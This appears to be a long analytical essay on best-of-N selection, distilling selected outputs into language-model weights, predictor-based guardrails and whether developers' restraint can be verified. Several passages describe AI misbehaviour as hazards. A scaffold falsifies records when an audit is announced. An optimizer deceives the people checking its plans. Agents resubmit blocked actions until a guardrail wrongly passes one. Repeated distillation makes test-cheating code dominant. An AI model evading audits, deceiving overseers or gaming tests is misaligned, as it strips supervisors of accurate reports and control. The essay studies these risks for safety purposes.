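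If *s* is 1 in 10,000 and *b* is 1 in 10 million (both invented figures), about one successful plan in a thousand is disastrous. That might describe a modest engineering project. For a much harder goal, *s* could also fall to 1 in 10 million, and half of the successful plans would then be disastrous. Bensinger and Yudkowsky, in effect, argue that *s* falls much faster than *b* as goals become more ambitious. Predicting a hostile AI poses a similar problem, because more demanding requests also make the innocent explanation less probable.

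In the hard case, where both chances are 1 in 10 million, best-of-100 would almost always release a plan that fails because of the N-fold cap. A scaffold would need about 3.5 million draws for an even chance of finding any successful plan. Plain selection from a human-like predictor therefore tends to become useless before it becomes dangerous in this way. A failed plan can still do harm, but it is less likely to defeat people's attempts to stop it.

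Iterated search removes much of the protection that comes from imitating people. If the scaffold repeatedly revises a plan to raise its estimated chance of success, the result may end up far from anything a person would write. If the estimate reflects how people would respond, each round also favours revisions that make the plan harder to interfere with. The safety concern is therefore considerably stronger for a long search over plans than for a choice among a hundred drafts.

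The argument also understates how much it matters whether the network itself does the searching. An inner optimizer with its own objective could study the people checking its plans and write plans to deceive them. Best-of-N has no such aim, although it will favour a misleading plan that scores well. Deception is therefore less likely with external selection, but overoptimization shows that selection can find many misleading outputs even when nothing intends to mislead.

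The claim about checking fails for some tasks. People can quickly and completely verify a set of 512 points or a method for multiplying matrices, even if they could never have found it themselves and don't understand the search that found it. These objects also do nothing except satisfy the stated conditions. A formal proof is similar, as long as the formal statement means what people think it means. For tasks like these, the result can be safe to use even when the search is very strong.

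A reliable check has to cover everything that matters about the output. A test suite can confirm that a program sorts every test list correctly and still miss code that sends the lists to someone else. A new drug or economic policy is even harder to check, because its effects depend on bodies, institutions and people's reactions.

The range in which external selection is safe is therefore fairly clear. It covers outputs that a program can check completely, and plans close enough to ordinary human work that disastrous ones are rare in the predictor's distribution. Outside that range, separating the search from the network helps people see how a plan was chosen, but doesn't help them judge whether to carry it out.

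### Can a predictor and a scaffold together be an agent?

A developer can keep goals out of the predictor and still build a system that pursues one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) introduced Scientist AI as a non-agentic alternative to the agents that companies were building. Its summary acknowledges that someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer and reporting what happened. The summary treats this as misuse, to be prevented by technical guardrails, security and law.

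One reader of the online summary objected that it drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. The paper contrasts a chess program, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier, which only outputs what it has learned from observations. The reader pointed out that a classifier can rate chess moves by quality, and that it becomes a chess player, without any change to the network, once somebody plays the highest-rated move.

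The same reader doubted that a powerful predictor would be unaware of its own situation, since a system that forms hypotheses about the world would probably form some about itself. Another objection was that several models of the world might fit the data equally well and give different but consistent answers, so the system could choose among them without anyone noticing. The Bayesian design partly answers this, because an ideal posterior averages over every model that fits and leaves no choice to make. But a real network only approximates that average, so the objection still applies.

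A defender of the approach, who didn't agree with everything in the paper, replied that agency comes in degrees and depends largely on training. Training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent if it rewards outcomes, measures them over long periods, and lets more of the world come between an action and its reward. Training on a company's share price over several years would be an extreme case. Reinforcement learning for current language models is much milder, and scoring each output on its own is milder still. The critic accepted this and agreed that the proposals pushed in the right direction, but thought people could easily build an agent by accident once a predictor's answers reliably affect the world.

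Another participant claimed that acting on a system's advice makes it an agent. The defender offered a useful test, which is whether the system changes its outputs when people change how they plan to respond. An agent does, because it chooses outputs to bring about a certain result. Self-fulfilling forecasts aside, a truthful predictor's answers follow a standard that doesn't depend on people's responses, so acting on them doesn't make it steer toward results in the way that makes agents worrying.

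The test clears the predictor but not necessarily the system around it. Suppose a scaffold asks an honest predictor how likely each of three plans is to succeed, and picks the highest (all the figures are invented):

| Plan | Chance of success if nobody audits the project | Chance of success if somebody does |
|---|---|---|
| Report every step to the operators | 60% | 60% |
| Leave out one awkward step | 90% | 30% |
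| Falsify the records | 70% | 80% |

The scaffold leaves out the awkward step when nobody audits the project. If the operators announce an audit, it falsifies the records instead. The predictor gives honest probabilities and has no preference between the plans, but the combined system changes its behaviour to evade its supervisors.

The best reply is that this agency is visible and optional. The instruction to choose the plan with the highest chance of success is a line of code, which a developer can read, replace or delete. The defender similarly argued that some scaffolding may turn a predictor into an agent, but a developer who can choose not to add it is in a much better position than one whose network became an agent in training. The defender also granted that a scaffold in a feedback loop with the world could in principle produce agency as dangerous as that from long-horizon reinforcement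 learning. Simply asking for a plan seemed much less worrying to the defender, a view the other participant found plausible but was not certain about.

Both sides agree that a predictor in a closed loop with the world can be an agent. They disagree mainly about how easily a developer can avoid building one. A reader added that agency probably makes a system more capable for the same amount of computation, so a less agentic method would need more computation to reach the same ability. That extra computation could bring some of the agency back. Nobody in the discussion knew the size of the net effect.

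### Do predictive guardrails make agents safer?

If developers are going to build agents anyway, one use for a predictor is to check each action before the agent takes it. This is the guardrail role that LawZero proposes for Scientist AI. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested the general arrangement with ordinary language models as the predictors. They compared three conditions:

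- The agent acts without any outside prediction.
- The agent may ask a second model to predict the consequences of an action, and may ignore the answer.
- A scaffold sends the agent's actions to the second model, blocks those it judges too risky, and asks the agent for a revised action, which it checks again.

The tests simulated office work and household tasks. In the office work, agents had to respect rules about tools, files and private information. The household tasks included cleaning a fan safely. Four models acted as agents, and the predictor was usually a second copy of the agent's model. The office safety score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the agent crosses a boundary. The household figure is the percentage of tasks the agent completed with confirmed safety. Each cell lists results without prediction, with optional prediction and with enforced prediction.

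| Agent | Office work: safety | Office work: task completion | Household tasks: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0% / 24.2% / 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4% / 20.0% / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3% / 28.9% / 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5% / 22.0% / 26.0% |

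The enforced guardrail raised the safety scores of all four agents in office work by 2.7 to 10.1 points. It did much worse in the household, where only Gemini completed more tasks safely. It also used 6.3 times as many tokens per task as running without prediction in office work, and 3.2 times as many in the household.

Letting agents choose whether to consult the predictor did little good. In office work, they consulted it in 25% to 47% of tasks and usually changed their next action afterwards, but at most 20% of those changes turned an unsafe action into a safe one. Some agents treated a forecast of zero risk as permission to proceed without further checks. The same kind of prediction was more useful when code could block an action than when the agent could interpret the prediction freely, which supports putting the decision in the scaffold.

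Zhao and colleagues also tested the predictors separately, using seven models and recordings of earlier tasks. Warnings were often less reliable for later actions than for the immediate one, and several models missed many more of the later risky actions. Overall accuracy hid this problem because most actions were safe. If 5% of actions are risky, for example, a predictor that never warns is right 95% of the time.

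To test whether the content of the guardrail's predictions mattered, they altered its feedback to Qwen3.5-27B in office work. When they kept the verdict on each action but replaced the explanation with irrelevant text, the safety score was 3.5 points higher than with the normal guardrail, and task completion was 10.5 points lower. When they reversed the predictions, so that the guardrail tended to block safe actions and allow risky ones, the safety score reached 90.1 and task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a high safety score alone is weak evidence that a guardrail can tell risky actions from safe ones.

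In another version, a sandbox ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported the actual result. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with the ordinary predictor. Accurate knowledge of the next step was apparently not enough, because some violations came from how later steps followed from it. Any guardrail that judges actions one at a time could miss such violations.

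The experiment doesn't test Scientist AI itself. The predictors were general-purpose language models without LawZero's consequence-invariant training, and they gave a verdict on risk instead of comparing the odds of a specified harm with and without the action. A predictor that estimated long-range harm well might do much better. But LawZero's design needs that ability, which was weakest in this experiment, and nobody has yet shown that LawZero's training method provides it.

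An enforced guardrail is also a selector, so an agent that keeps revising a blocked action is searching for a version the guardrail will approve. If the guardrail wrongly approves 5% of dangerous actions and the agent proposes ten different versions of one, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%, assuming the errors are independent. Feedback explaining each refusal could make later versions more likely to pass, whether or not they are safer. A scaffold can limit this by allowing few revisions and by stopping the task for human review after a serious warning, though these limits also interrupt a good deal of harmless work.

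## Why do developers train selected outputs back into the weights?

A scaffold that selects among a predictor's outputs must repeat the search for every answer. If it draws 100 programs to release one, it uses about a hundred times the computation of a single draw. A developer can avoid this by training the network on the selected outputs, so that a single draw becomes about as good as the best of many.

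### How selected outputs get into the weights

The simplest method is to fine-tune the network on accepted samples. Suppose the network writes a correct program 2% of the time. The developer gives it 10,000 programming tasks, samples 100 programs for each and keeps those that pass the tests. The million samples include about 20,000 passing programs, covering about 8,700 of the tasks. The developer then trains the network on these programs with the same next-token prediction loss as in pre-training. If training worked perfectly, the network would write only passing programs on these tasks, and each passing program would be fifty times as likely as before.

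A network trained on selected outputs still learns accurate probabilities, but for text that a selector chose, and the selector's criterion determines what that text looks like. The network is easy to mistake for a pure predictor because both are trained with the same loss.

Expert iteration repeats the process and uses the network to improve the search. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced the method and applied it to the board game Hex. The network is a fast "apprentice" that suggests moves without looking ahead. The "expert" is a slower tree search, which explores sequences of moves and replies. They improve each other in a cycle:

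1. The expert searches from many positions and picks a move in each, using the apprentice's suggestions to decide where to look.
2. The apprentice learns to predict the expert's moves.
3. The expert searches again with the better apprentice and finds better moves.

A search can find a strong move in one position, but it learns nothing that carries over to others. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out that a network can generalize. DeepMind's AlphaZero trained its networks on games against itself to predict the value of positions and the choices of the search they guided. It reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi, so a network that imitates its own search is not limited to human level. Board games suit this method unusually well because a program can determine exactly who won from the rules.

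Best-of-N distillation, or BOND, applies the idea to language models. Sessa and colleagues used their formula for the probability of each output under best-of-N as a training target. BOND combines two signals:

- **Imitation:** the network learns to predict the winners of best-of-N, as in fine-tuning on accepted samples.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the network writes its own answers, and the reward for each is the logarithm of the fraction of the original network's answers that score no higher.

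Because the reward is logarithmic, moving an answer from the 1st percentile to the 2nd increases the reward as much as moving it from the 50th to the 100th. The reward therefore discourages bad answers more than it encourages excellent ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes BOND less prone to reward hacking than ordinary reinforcement learning.

Imitation alone can spread the network's probability over too many answers, and reinforcement learning alone can concentrate it on too few. In a test on summarizing articles, with best-of-8 as the target, an equal mixture of the two came close to the target on both of the paper's measures of distance. Imitation alone did clearly worse on the selector's ranking.

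The developer can also repeat the distillation. The best of two draws from a best-of-2 distribution is the best of four draws from the original, so ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 would equal best-of-1,024, and twenty would equal roughly best-of-a-million. Each round needs only a few draws per prompt, so the effective N grows exponentially with the number of rounds while the sampling grows linearly. Best-of-N's cap on how likely any output can become applies to each round, but not to the whole series.

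This depends on each round reproducing its target exactly. If the selector only passes or fails a program and one in a million passes, the early rounds will almost never contain a success to train on. Repeated distillation, like iterated search, works better when the selector gives partial credit.

Repetition also has drawbacks. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, call iterative BOND "prohibitively expensive in practice" because every round requires several samples for each prompt, and they propose a faster approximation. They also prove that if the developer doesn't mix the original network back in, repeated best-of-N converges to a network that no other can beat more than half the time, according to the selector's rankings. Such a network gives only the selector's top-ranked answers, including any that rank highly because of the selector's mistakes. Mixing in the original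 network at every round keeps the result closer to it.

### The cost of selecting every time

Suppose each sample costs one cent. A single draw then costs $0.01 and best-of-100 costs $1.00, so selection adds 99 cents to every answer. If a distillation run costs $1 million and produces a network whose single draws are as good as the best of 100, it pays for itself after about a million answers. In general,

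answers needed = cost of distillation / ((N − 1) × cost per draw)

The cost per draw should include checking, because the scaffold checks every candidate. The table assumes that the developer still checks the distilled network's one answer.

| Draws per answer | Extra cost per answer, free checks | Answers needed to recover $1 million | Answers needed if each check costs 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
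| 10 | $0.09 | 11.1 million | 1.9 million |
| 100 | $0.99 | 1.01 million | 168,000 |
| 1,000 | $9.99 | 100,000 | 17,000 |

These are small numbers for a popular product. A hypothetical service with 10 million requests a day would recover the million dollars in about two and a half hours and then save $9.9 million a day.

The saving is even larger for agents because a long task involves many choices. If an agent takes 100 steps and the scaffold uses best-of-100 at each one, selection adds $99 to the cost of the task.

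A developer that already uses external selection has most of what it needs for distillation. For each request, best-of-100 sampling produces 100 scored answers, one selected and 99 rejected. The logs that let people inspect the selection are also training data, so the developer might not have to pay to generate new samples.

Distillation rarely matches its target exactly, so recovering its cost takes longer. If the distilled network is only as good as best-of-10, the developer saves nine cents an answer and needs 11 million answers to recover the cost.

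A developer can also combine distillation with selection. If a distilled network matches best-of-100, picking the best of 100 answers from it gives the quality of best-of-10,000 from the original network. A competitor that never distils would have to draw a hundred times as many samples to match that quality. So even a company willing to do the extra sampling that selection requires has a reason to distil.

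Distillation saves nothing on a problem that needs solving only once. Finding a faster way to multiply matrices may take thousands of samples, but anyone can then use the method without sampling again. At a cent a sample, a search with a million samples costs $10,000, but there are no later searches for distillation to make cheaper. This is one reason AlphaEvolve works well with fixed weights.

Even so, the AlphaEvolve white paper presents distillation as a natural next step. Developers would train the next generation of language models to reproduce what the current ones achieve with AlphaEvolve's help, which would probably improve the next AlphaEvolve too. The benefit would come from skills that carry over to other problems, but the white paper doesn't measure its size.

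### What happened in practice

Repeated sampling can be very expensive. In December 2024, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, measured OpenAI's o3-preview on 100 private puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle, at a retail cost of $2,680, or about $27 a puzzle. With 1,024 samples per puzzle, it scored 87.5% but used 172 times as much computation, which would cost about $4,600 a puzzle at the same rate.

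The full version of o3 that OpenAI released in 2025 did much worse on the same test, scoring 41% and 53% at low and medium settings, according to The Decoder. But by 2026, ARC Prize had verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 a puzzle, about one-fiftieth the price of the cheaper o3-preview run.

Several changes besides distillation could have contributed to this fall in price. Computing became cheaper, companies changed their prices, and developers trained newer models on more data and with more reinforcement learning. Later models may also have seen more puzzles of this kind. Whatever the cause, the figures show that an ability which once needed many samples can become cheap within about a year and a half. To a developer considering whether to stay with external selection, the expensive method therefore looks temporary.

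Li, Jiao and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *SkillGate*. They trained an agent to choose among "skills", which are files of instructions for particular kinds of task. For each task the agent saw the names and short descriptions of 16 files. One had the right instructions, five were misleading, and the other ten were filler from a public library. They compared letting the agent choose with having a separate model choose for it. All the agents had 9 billion parameters, and each row below covers 70 tasks with four attempts at each.

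| Who chooses the file | Which agent does the task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained agent | Untrained | 37.1% |
| A separate copy of the 9-billion-parameter model | Untrained | 40.7% |
| A separate 27-billion-parameter model | Untrained | 36.8% |
| A ranking model that scores each file separately | Untrained | 31.8% |
| The researchers, who know the answer | Untrained | 48.2% |
| The agent trained with SkillGate | Trained | 50.0% |
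| The researchers, who know the answer | Trained | 52.9% |

"Untrained" means that the agent had been fine-tuned on examples but had not had the reinforcement learning. Training selection into the agent beat all three outside selectors, but the comparison is uneven because the outside selectors had to work with the weaker agent. Even with a perfect choice of file, that agent reached only 48.2%. The missing test is an outside selector paired with the trained agent. The last row suggests that a perfect outside selector would then have come out about three points ahead.

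The 27-billion-parameter model also chose the right file more often than the smaller one (69% versus 60%), but the agent completed fewer tasks with the larger model's help. An outside selector can make a good choice that the network fails to use well.

The experiment also casts doubt on the assumption that outcome-based reinforcement learning is enough to train selection into the weights. When Li and colleagues rewarded an agent only for completing tasks, it opened both the right file and misleading files more often. They examined 12,800 training attempts to find out why. The tokens that name the chosen file typically made up 0.14% of an attempt, so they received little of the training signal. In nearly two-fifths of the attempts where the agent opened the right file, training discouraged the choice because the agent went on to do worse than in its other attempts at the same task.

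Li and colleagues addressed this by judging the choice of file separately. The agent gets credit for opening the right file and no other, whether or not it completes the task. The agent trained this way completed 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 42.1% for the agent rewarded only for outcomes. The method needs training tasks whose right file is already known, and Li and colleagues ran each version only once. The agent also learned to select files to read, not finished outputs, so the result only indirectly supports the broader case for training selection into the weights.

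### When training loses ability

Training a network to succeed on the first try can make it less likely to succeed when given many tries. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small code model, on about 2,500 programming problems. They then measured the chance that one sample was correct and the chance that at least one of 128 was.

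| Test problems | Model | One sample | Any of 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Before training | 21.1% | 54.1% |
| CodeContests | After training | 25.7% | 51.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | Before training | 21.1% | 51.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | After training | 26.8% | 49.3% |

The trained model is better for a developer who samples one output, but the original is slightly better for a developer who samples 128 and has tests good enough to recognize a correct program. Training made the model more confident and its samples less varied, so some correct solutions that used to appear occasionally became very rare. Bagirov and colleagues cite other studies that found the same pattern in mathematics and visual reasoning.

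Training can also lose much more than it gains if the developer scores answers badly. The figures above come from a reward equal to the share of tests that a program passed. When the researchers rewarded only programs that passed every test, the chance of a correct first sample on CodeContests fell from 21.1% to 9.2%, and the chance of a correct program in 128 samples fell to 22.7%.

But the loss of variety isn't inevitable. Bagirov and colleagues also rewarded each program for the best score in the groups of programs it belongs to. Suppose the network writes four programs that pass 0%, 0%, 50% and 100% of the tests. Ordinary training compares each with the average of 37.5%, so it encourages the half-right program as well as the fully correct one. If programs are instead rewarded for the best score in each possible pair, the half-right program's pairs average 67%. That is also the average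 across all four programs, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. Training encourages only the fully correct program, whose pairs always have a best score of 100%.

A version of this method improved the best of 128 samples on all five sets of test problems, compared with the original model. The average share of tests passed by the best program rose only from 71.0% to 71.8% on CodeContests, but from 61.9% to 71.0% on a set of basic Python problems. The first sample improved too. A developer can evidently train selected outputs into the weights and still benefit from drawing many samples, which removes much of the capability argument for leaving the weights unchanged.

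Robotics provides a more striking failure. In *Generative Value Classifier*, Swerdlow, Dong and Finn (2026) trained one network by imitation to propose robot actions and another, the critic, to estimate the reward each action would eventually bring. At each decision, the system drew up to eight proposals and carried out the one with the highest estimate. The researchers compared this with a "distilled" network, which learned to output a high-scoring action directly.

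| Simulated task | Best-of-N | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| Put a square nut on a peg | 96% halfway through training | 78–90% halfway through, 96% by the end |
| Assemble a frame and hang a tool on it | 91% | Near zero |
| Solve a puzzle, learning only from recorded data | 40% | About 30%, then declining |

Swerdlow and colleagues attribute the difference to which actions each method can choose. Best-of-N chooses only among actions the imitating network proposes, which resemble those in its data. The distilled network adjusts its action in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate, so it can end up with unfamiliar actions whose value the critic overestimates. It failed on the tool-hanging task at all ten tested settings of the penalty for straying from the imitating network.

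This is weaker evidence against distillation than it appears, because the researchers trained the distilled network to maximize the critic's score directly instead of training it on selected actions. Fine-tuning on accepted samples would have kept it closer to familiar actions. In the first two tasks, the best-of-N system also included some distillation, because its proposing network kept learning from a store of past attempts whose actions the critic had already selected. Only the puzzle task, where the proposing network learned from a fixed set of recorded data, compares distillation with selection from a network that never learns from its own selected actions.

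Neither experiment gives most developers a strong reason to stop at external selection. The code model lost a few points at 128 draws, but that is far more draws per answer than would be practical in most products. The robot experiment mainly shows that one method of distillation is fragile. Where selecting from an imitating network's outputs works better, as it did for Swerdlow and colleagues, developers may keep doing it for performance alone.

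### Routes that nobody has to choose

Even if a developer never trains on its selected outputs, they can reach another network's weights, most directly when a rival trains on them. The imitation half of BOND requires only the winning answers, so a company that buys a few hundred thousand answers from a best-of-100 service can train on them without seeing the selector, the scores or the rejected drafts. At an invented price of $1 an answer, 100,000 answers would cost $100,000, and the rival wouldn't have to build its own selector. The original developer can forbid this in its terms of service and look for customers who make suspiciously many requests, but it can't stop all copying unless it stops selling answers.

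Selected outputs can also enter the training data through the internet, because people publish the AI outputs they like and discard the rest. A programmer might ask for twenty versions of a function and commit the one that works, and the next crawl of public code may collect it. Suppose that 2% of human-written programs for some task use the fastest method, and that selected AI programs, all of which use it, come to make up a tenth of the training data for that task. An accurate predictor trained on this mixture should use the fastest method 11.8% of the time, almost six times as often as one trained only on human text, even though its developer trained it only to predict.

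Human writing also goes through selection, since editors reject manuscripts and programmers delete code that fails. AI outputs differ because they can become training data for the model's successors, so a selector's preferences can build up over several generations. A developer could reduce this by training only on old text or by removing outputs it recognizes from its own logs, but it has no logs of other companies' models. Scientist AI's contextualization would keep an answer from counting as true because it is popular, but selected AI text would still influence predictions of what people write.

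The developer's own routine decisions are a third route. Suppose a company trains 16 versions of a predictor and releases the one whose answers users rate highest. This choice applies up to four bits of selection for pleasing users, even though it doesn't change any version's weights. If the company starts the next round of training from the winner, those bits accumulate. Consequence-invariant training would rule this out.

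Reusing the robots' past attempts was another routine decision, since this is standard practice in reinforcement learning. But when a selector chose the recorded actions, imitating them trains its choices into the network. A developer who wants to keep selected outputs out of the weights therefore has to trace the source of all training data, including data the system collected itself.

### Has anyone held back?

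Developers normally train on selected outputs. Sessa and colleagues list reinforcement learning against a model of human preferences as a standard stage of training a leading language model. Developers have since added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, as in the experiment on programming problems.

In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Yoshua Bengio said that companies are so focused on surviving the competition that they concentrate on small changes to the current approach. They have the money to try a different one, he said, but it would also take people, new code and a shift of focus. He blamed the pressure of competition rather than bad intentions.

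Wiblin doubted Bengio's claim that Scientist AI might also turn out more capable, since companies would then have a reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that companies did not really understand the idea, partly because he had not yet published the mathematics. The paper has been available since July, so this explanation should matter less over time. Wiblin also pointed out that a leading company risks falling behind if it moves, say, 20% of its staff to a method that fails, whereas a company already behind has less to lose and might leap ahead. Bengio found this plausible, but neither named a company that might do it.

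Bengio compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Using the earlier cost figures, suppose two companies sell answers of best-of-100 quality and both start with external selection, so each answer costs them $1. If one distils successfully, it can sell answers at 50 cents and make a large profit, while the other loses money at that price. If both distil, competition may push the price down to a few cents, and neither gains an advantage. Each company does better by distilling whatever the other does, even if both would prefer that neither take on the added risk.

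The dilemma is weaker where external selection works as well as training or costs little extra, as in one-off searches, low-volume work such as scientific research, and perhaps guardrails, which need only one judgement per action. It is strongest in high-volume products, where companies earn money on every answer, and in long agentic tasks, where selection at every step is expensive.

LawZero is the clearest case of an organization trying to do without outcome-based training, but it hasn't had to compete on these terms. According to the summary published with the interview, it had raised about $35 million, and a full-scale model would cost billions. Demand is also affecting its plans. Bengio said "what the world is demanding and building" are agents, and that his recent work extends the design to an agent, using a predictor trained "in a modified way" that he believes would keep the safety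 guarantees. The July paper defers the mathematics needed to check this.

Several developers, including OpenAI, have made a narrower commitment. They say they avoid rewarding or penalizing a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Their reason is that people can read this text for signs of misbehaviour, and training it to look good could teach the model to hide them.

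Leaving the reasoning unscored is real restraint, since a developer could probably make it tidier or more pleasing by scoring it. But a company gives up little by doing this compared with abandoning distillation, and the restraint protects something the company uses itself. The rest of outcome-based reinforcement learning also stays in place, and rewarding the final answer still makes the reasoning that led to it more probable. Selection therefore shapes the reasoning even though only the answer is scored.

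A developer can also easily break such a commitment by accident. The training system has to separate the reasoning from the answer before it sends anything to the grader. If one of many training environments leaves the reasoning in, the grader will score both, and the developer may notice only months later, if at all. To keep the commitment, a company therefore needs to check its training records regularly, and outsiders have to trust that it does.

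### Could an outsider verify restraint?

An outsider who can only buy answers has very little evidence of whether a developer has trained selected outputs back into the weights. An answer from a distilled network can be identical to the best of 100 samples from a pure predictor. Speed and price are weak clues, because a company can draw the samples in parallel and sell the answers at a loss.

An auditor with access to the network's own probabilities could run some tests for training on selected outputs. An accurate predictor should use the fastest sorting method about as often as the programmers in its data do. If that rate is 2%, the method should appear in about 20 of 1,000 requested programs, and finding it in 600 would be strong evidence of training on selected programs. The auditor could also measure how well the network predicts new human text, because training on selected outputs usually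 makes those predictions worse. The reduced variety that Bagirov and colleagues found is another sign.

These tests can catch heavy distillation, but a clean result doesn't rule it out. A small amount might not change the measurements noticeably, and selected text that entered the training data from the internet would produce the same signs even if the company had kept its promise. The auditor also needs to know what a pure predictor with the same training data would have done. Worst of all, a dishonest company could give the auditor one network and its customers another.

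A promise to keep weights frozen is easier to check. When pre-training ends, the company could publish a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. An inspector with access to the company's servers could later compute the hash of the weights in use and check that it matches. This would reveal any later training, however small, without making the weights public. It wouldn't show what the company had done before publishing the hash, so the inspector would also need records of the training data, the loss and how the company chose among saved versions.

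Monitoring computing power would help less. A $1 million distillation run is only 1% of a $100 million training budget, and the samples it uses could be outputs the company generated while serving customers. An inspector might see nothing unusual in how the company uses its chips.

The commitment about the chain of thought is harder to verify than frozen weights, because it allows the weights to change and restricts only what the grader sees. An inspector would have to read the code that prepares transcripts for grading in every training environment and confirm that the company actually ran that code. Outsiders can do this only to the extent that the developer gives them access.

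## What does a network acquire from training on selected outputs?

Distillation changes the network's weights, and the network uses the new weights for every later request, including requests no selector has scored. It therefore matters how much optimization the training puts into the weights and what else the network learns.

### Fine-tuning on accepted samples is a form of reinforcement learning

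Fine-tuning on accepted samples uses the same loss as ordinary prediction, but its update closely matches that of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning rule from 1992. REINFORCE multiplies the adjustment for each answer by that answer's reward.

Suppose the selector gives each answer to a prompt a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and let *p* be the chance that the network's answer passes. Let *g* be the adjustment that makes a given answer more probable (the gradient of its log-probability). Failing answers contribute nothing to REINFORCE, and passing answers make up a fraction *p* of the total, so on average

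REINFORCE update = *p* × (average of *g* over passing answers)

Fine-tuning on accepted samples drops the failures before averaging, so

fine-tuning update = average of *g* over passing answers

Both updates point in the same direction, but the fine-tuning update is 1/*p* times as long, where *p* is the fraction of answers that pass. If 2% of answers pass, it is fifty times as long, and a developer could cancel that difference by taking smaller steps.

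Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive this result as part of a more general one. They show that several popular training methods each push up some increasing function of *p*. REINFORCE pushes up *p* itself, and fine-tuning on accepted samples pushes up its logarithm. GRPO, which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, pushes up something close to the arcsine of the square root of *p*. For a single prompt, the best solution under all of these methods is to put all the probability on passing answers.

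This matters most for tasks with many steps. If a developer fine-tunes only on successful forty-step attempts, early steps get credit for the final result, as in outcome-based reinforcement learning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes fine-tuning on accepted samples as very widely used and poorly documented, and lists Meta's Llama 2 Chat among the models trained with it. A company that fine-tunes this way could truthfully say that it trains its network only to predict text.

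Fine-tuning on selected outputs matches REINFORCE exactly only under some conditions. Relative to REINFORCE, fine-tuning scales each prompt's update by 1/*p*, where *p* is the network's pass rate on that prompt. With many prompts, *p* varies, so the two methods' combined updates can point in different directions. For example, if the network passes one task half the time and another 1% of the time, fine-tuning gives the easy task twice the weight that REINFORCE does and the hard task 100 times the weight.

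In practice the difference is smaller, because a developer who draws only a few answers per prompt usually gets no passing answer on a hard task and has to skip it. By Davis and Recht's formula, the multiplier for M draws is

(1 − (1 − *p*)^M) / *p*

With four draws, this is 1.9 for the easy task and 3.9 for the hard one. As M grows, it approaches 1/*p*.

The samples also have to come from the current network. If a developer collects accepted samples once and trains on them for a long time, the network learns to imitate that collection and then stops improving. REINFORCE instead keeps drawing new samples. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward as a repeated cycle of filtering the network's samples and training the network on the ones that pass.

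Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on mathematics in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They trained two small open-weight models on a collection of about 860,000 problems, drawing four answers per problem in each round, and tested them on three other sets of problems. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
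|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Accepted samples only | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| Accepted samples, corrected for changes in the network since it wrote them | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Fine-tuning on accepted samples came within about two points of REINFORCE on one model and beat it on the other, which fits the derivation. The REINFORCE runs also gave wrong answers a reward of −1, which adds noise to the update without changing its average direction. Xiong and colleagues found that training on problems where all four answers were wrong could do real harm. Training only on accepted samples quickly made the network's answers less varied, and GRPO overtook it later in training.

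### Repeated rounds and a rare cheat

Repeated distillation compounds the effect of selection, as in the earlier example where ten rounds of best-of-2 equalled best-of-1,024. To see why, suppose that a fraction *u* of the predictor's answers rank at or below a certain answer. The best of N draws ranks that low only if all N do, which has probability *u*^N. A network that perfectly reproduces best-of-N therefore falls at or below that rank with probability *u*^N on a single draw. If the developer now runs best-of-N on the new network, the probability becomes (*u*^N)^N. After K rounds it is

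*u*^(N^K)

which is what a single pass of best-of-N^K on the original predictor would give.

Suppose one in a million programs drawn from the predictor cheats the tests and outscores every honest program, while the best honest program appears once in 10,000 draws. The table shows how often a single draw produces each one after successive rounds of training on the best of 100 draws.

| Rounds | Equivalent N | Cheating program | Best honest program |
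|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 63% | 37% |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

After two rounds, the training looks successful. An auditor who read 100 of the network's programs would have a 37% chance of finding no cheat. After one more round, cheating is the most common result. A scaffold that ran best-of-100 on the original predictor would release the cheat 0.01% of the time, however long it stayed in service. Each pass can make the cheat at most 100 times more likely, and these increases don't compound because the predictor isn't trained on the selected outputs.

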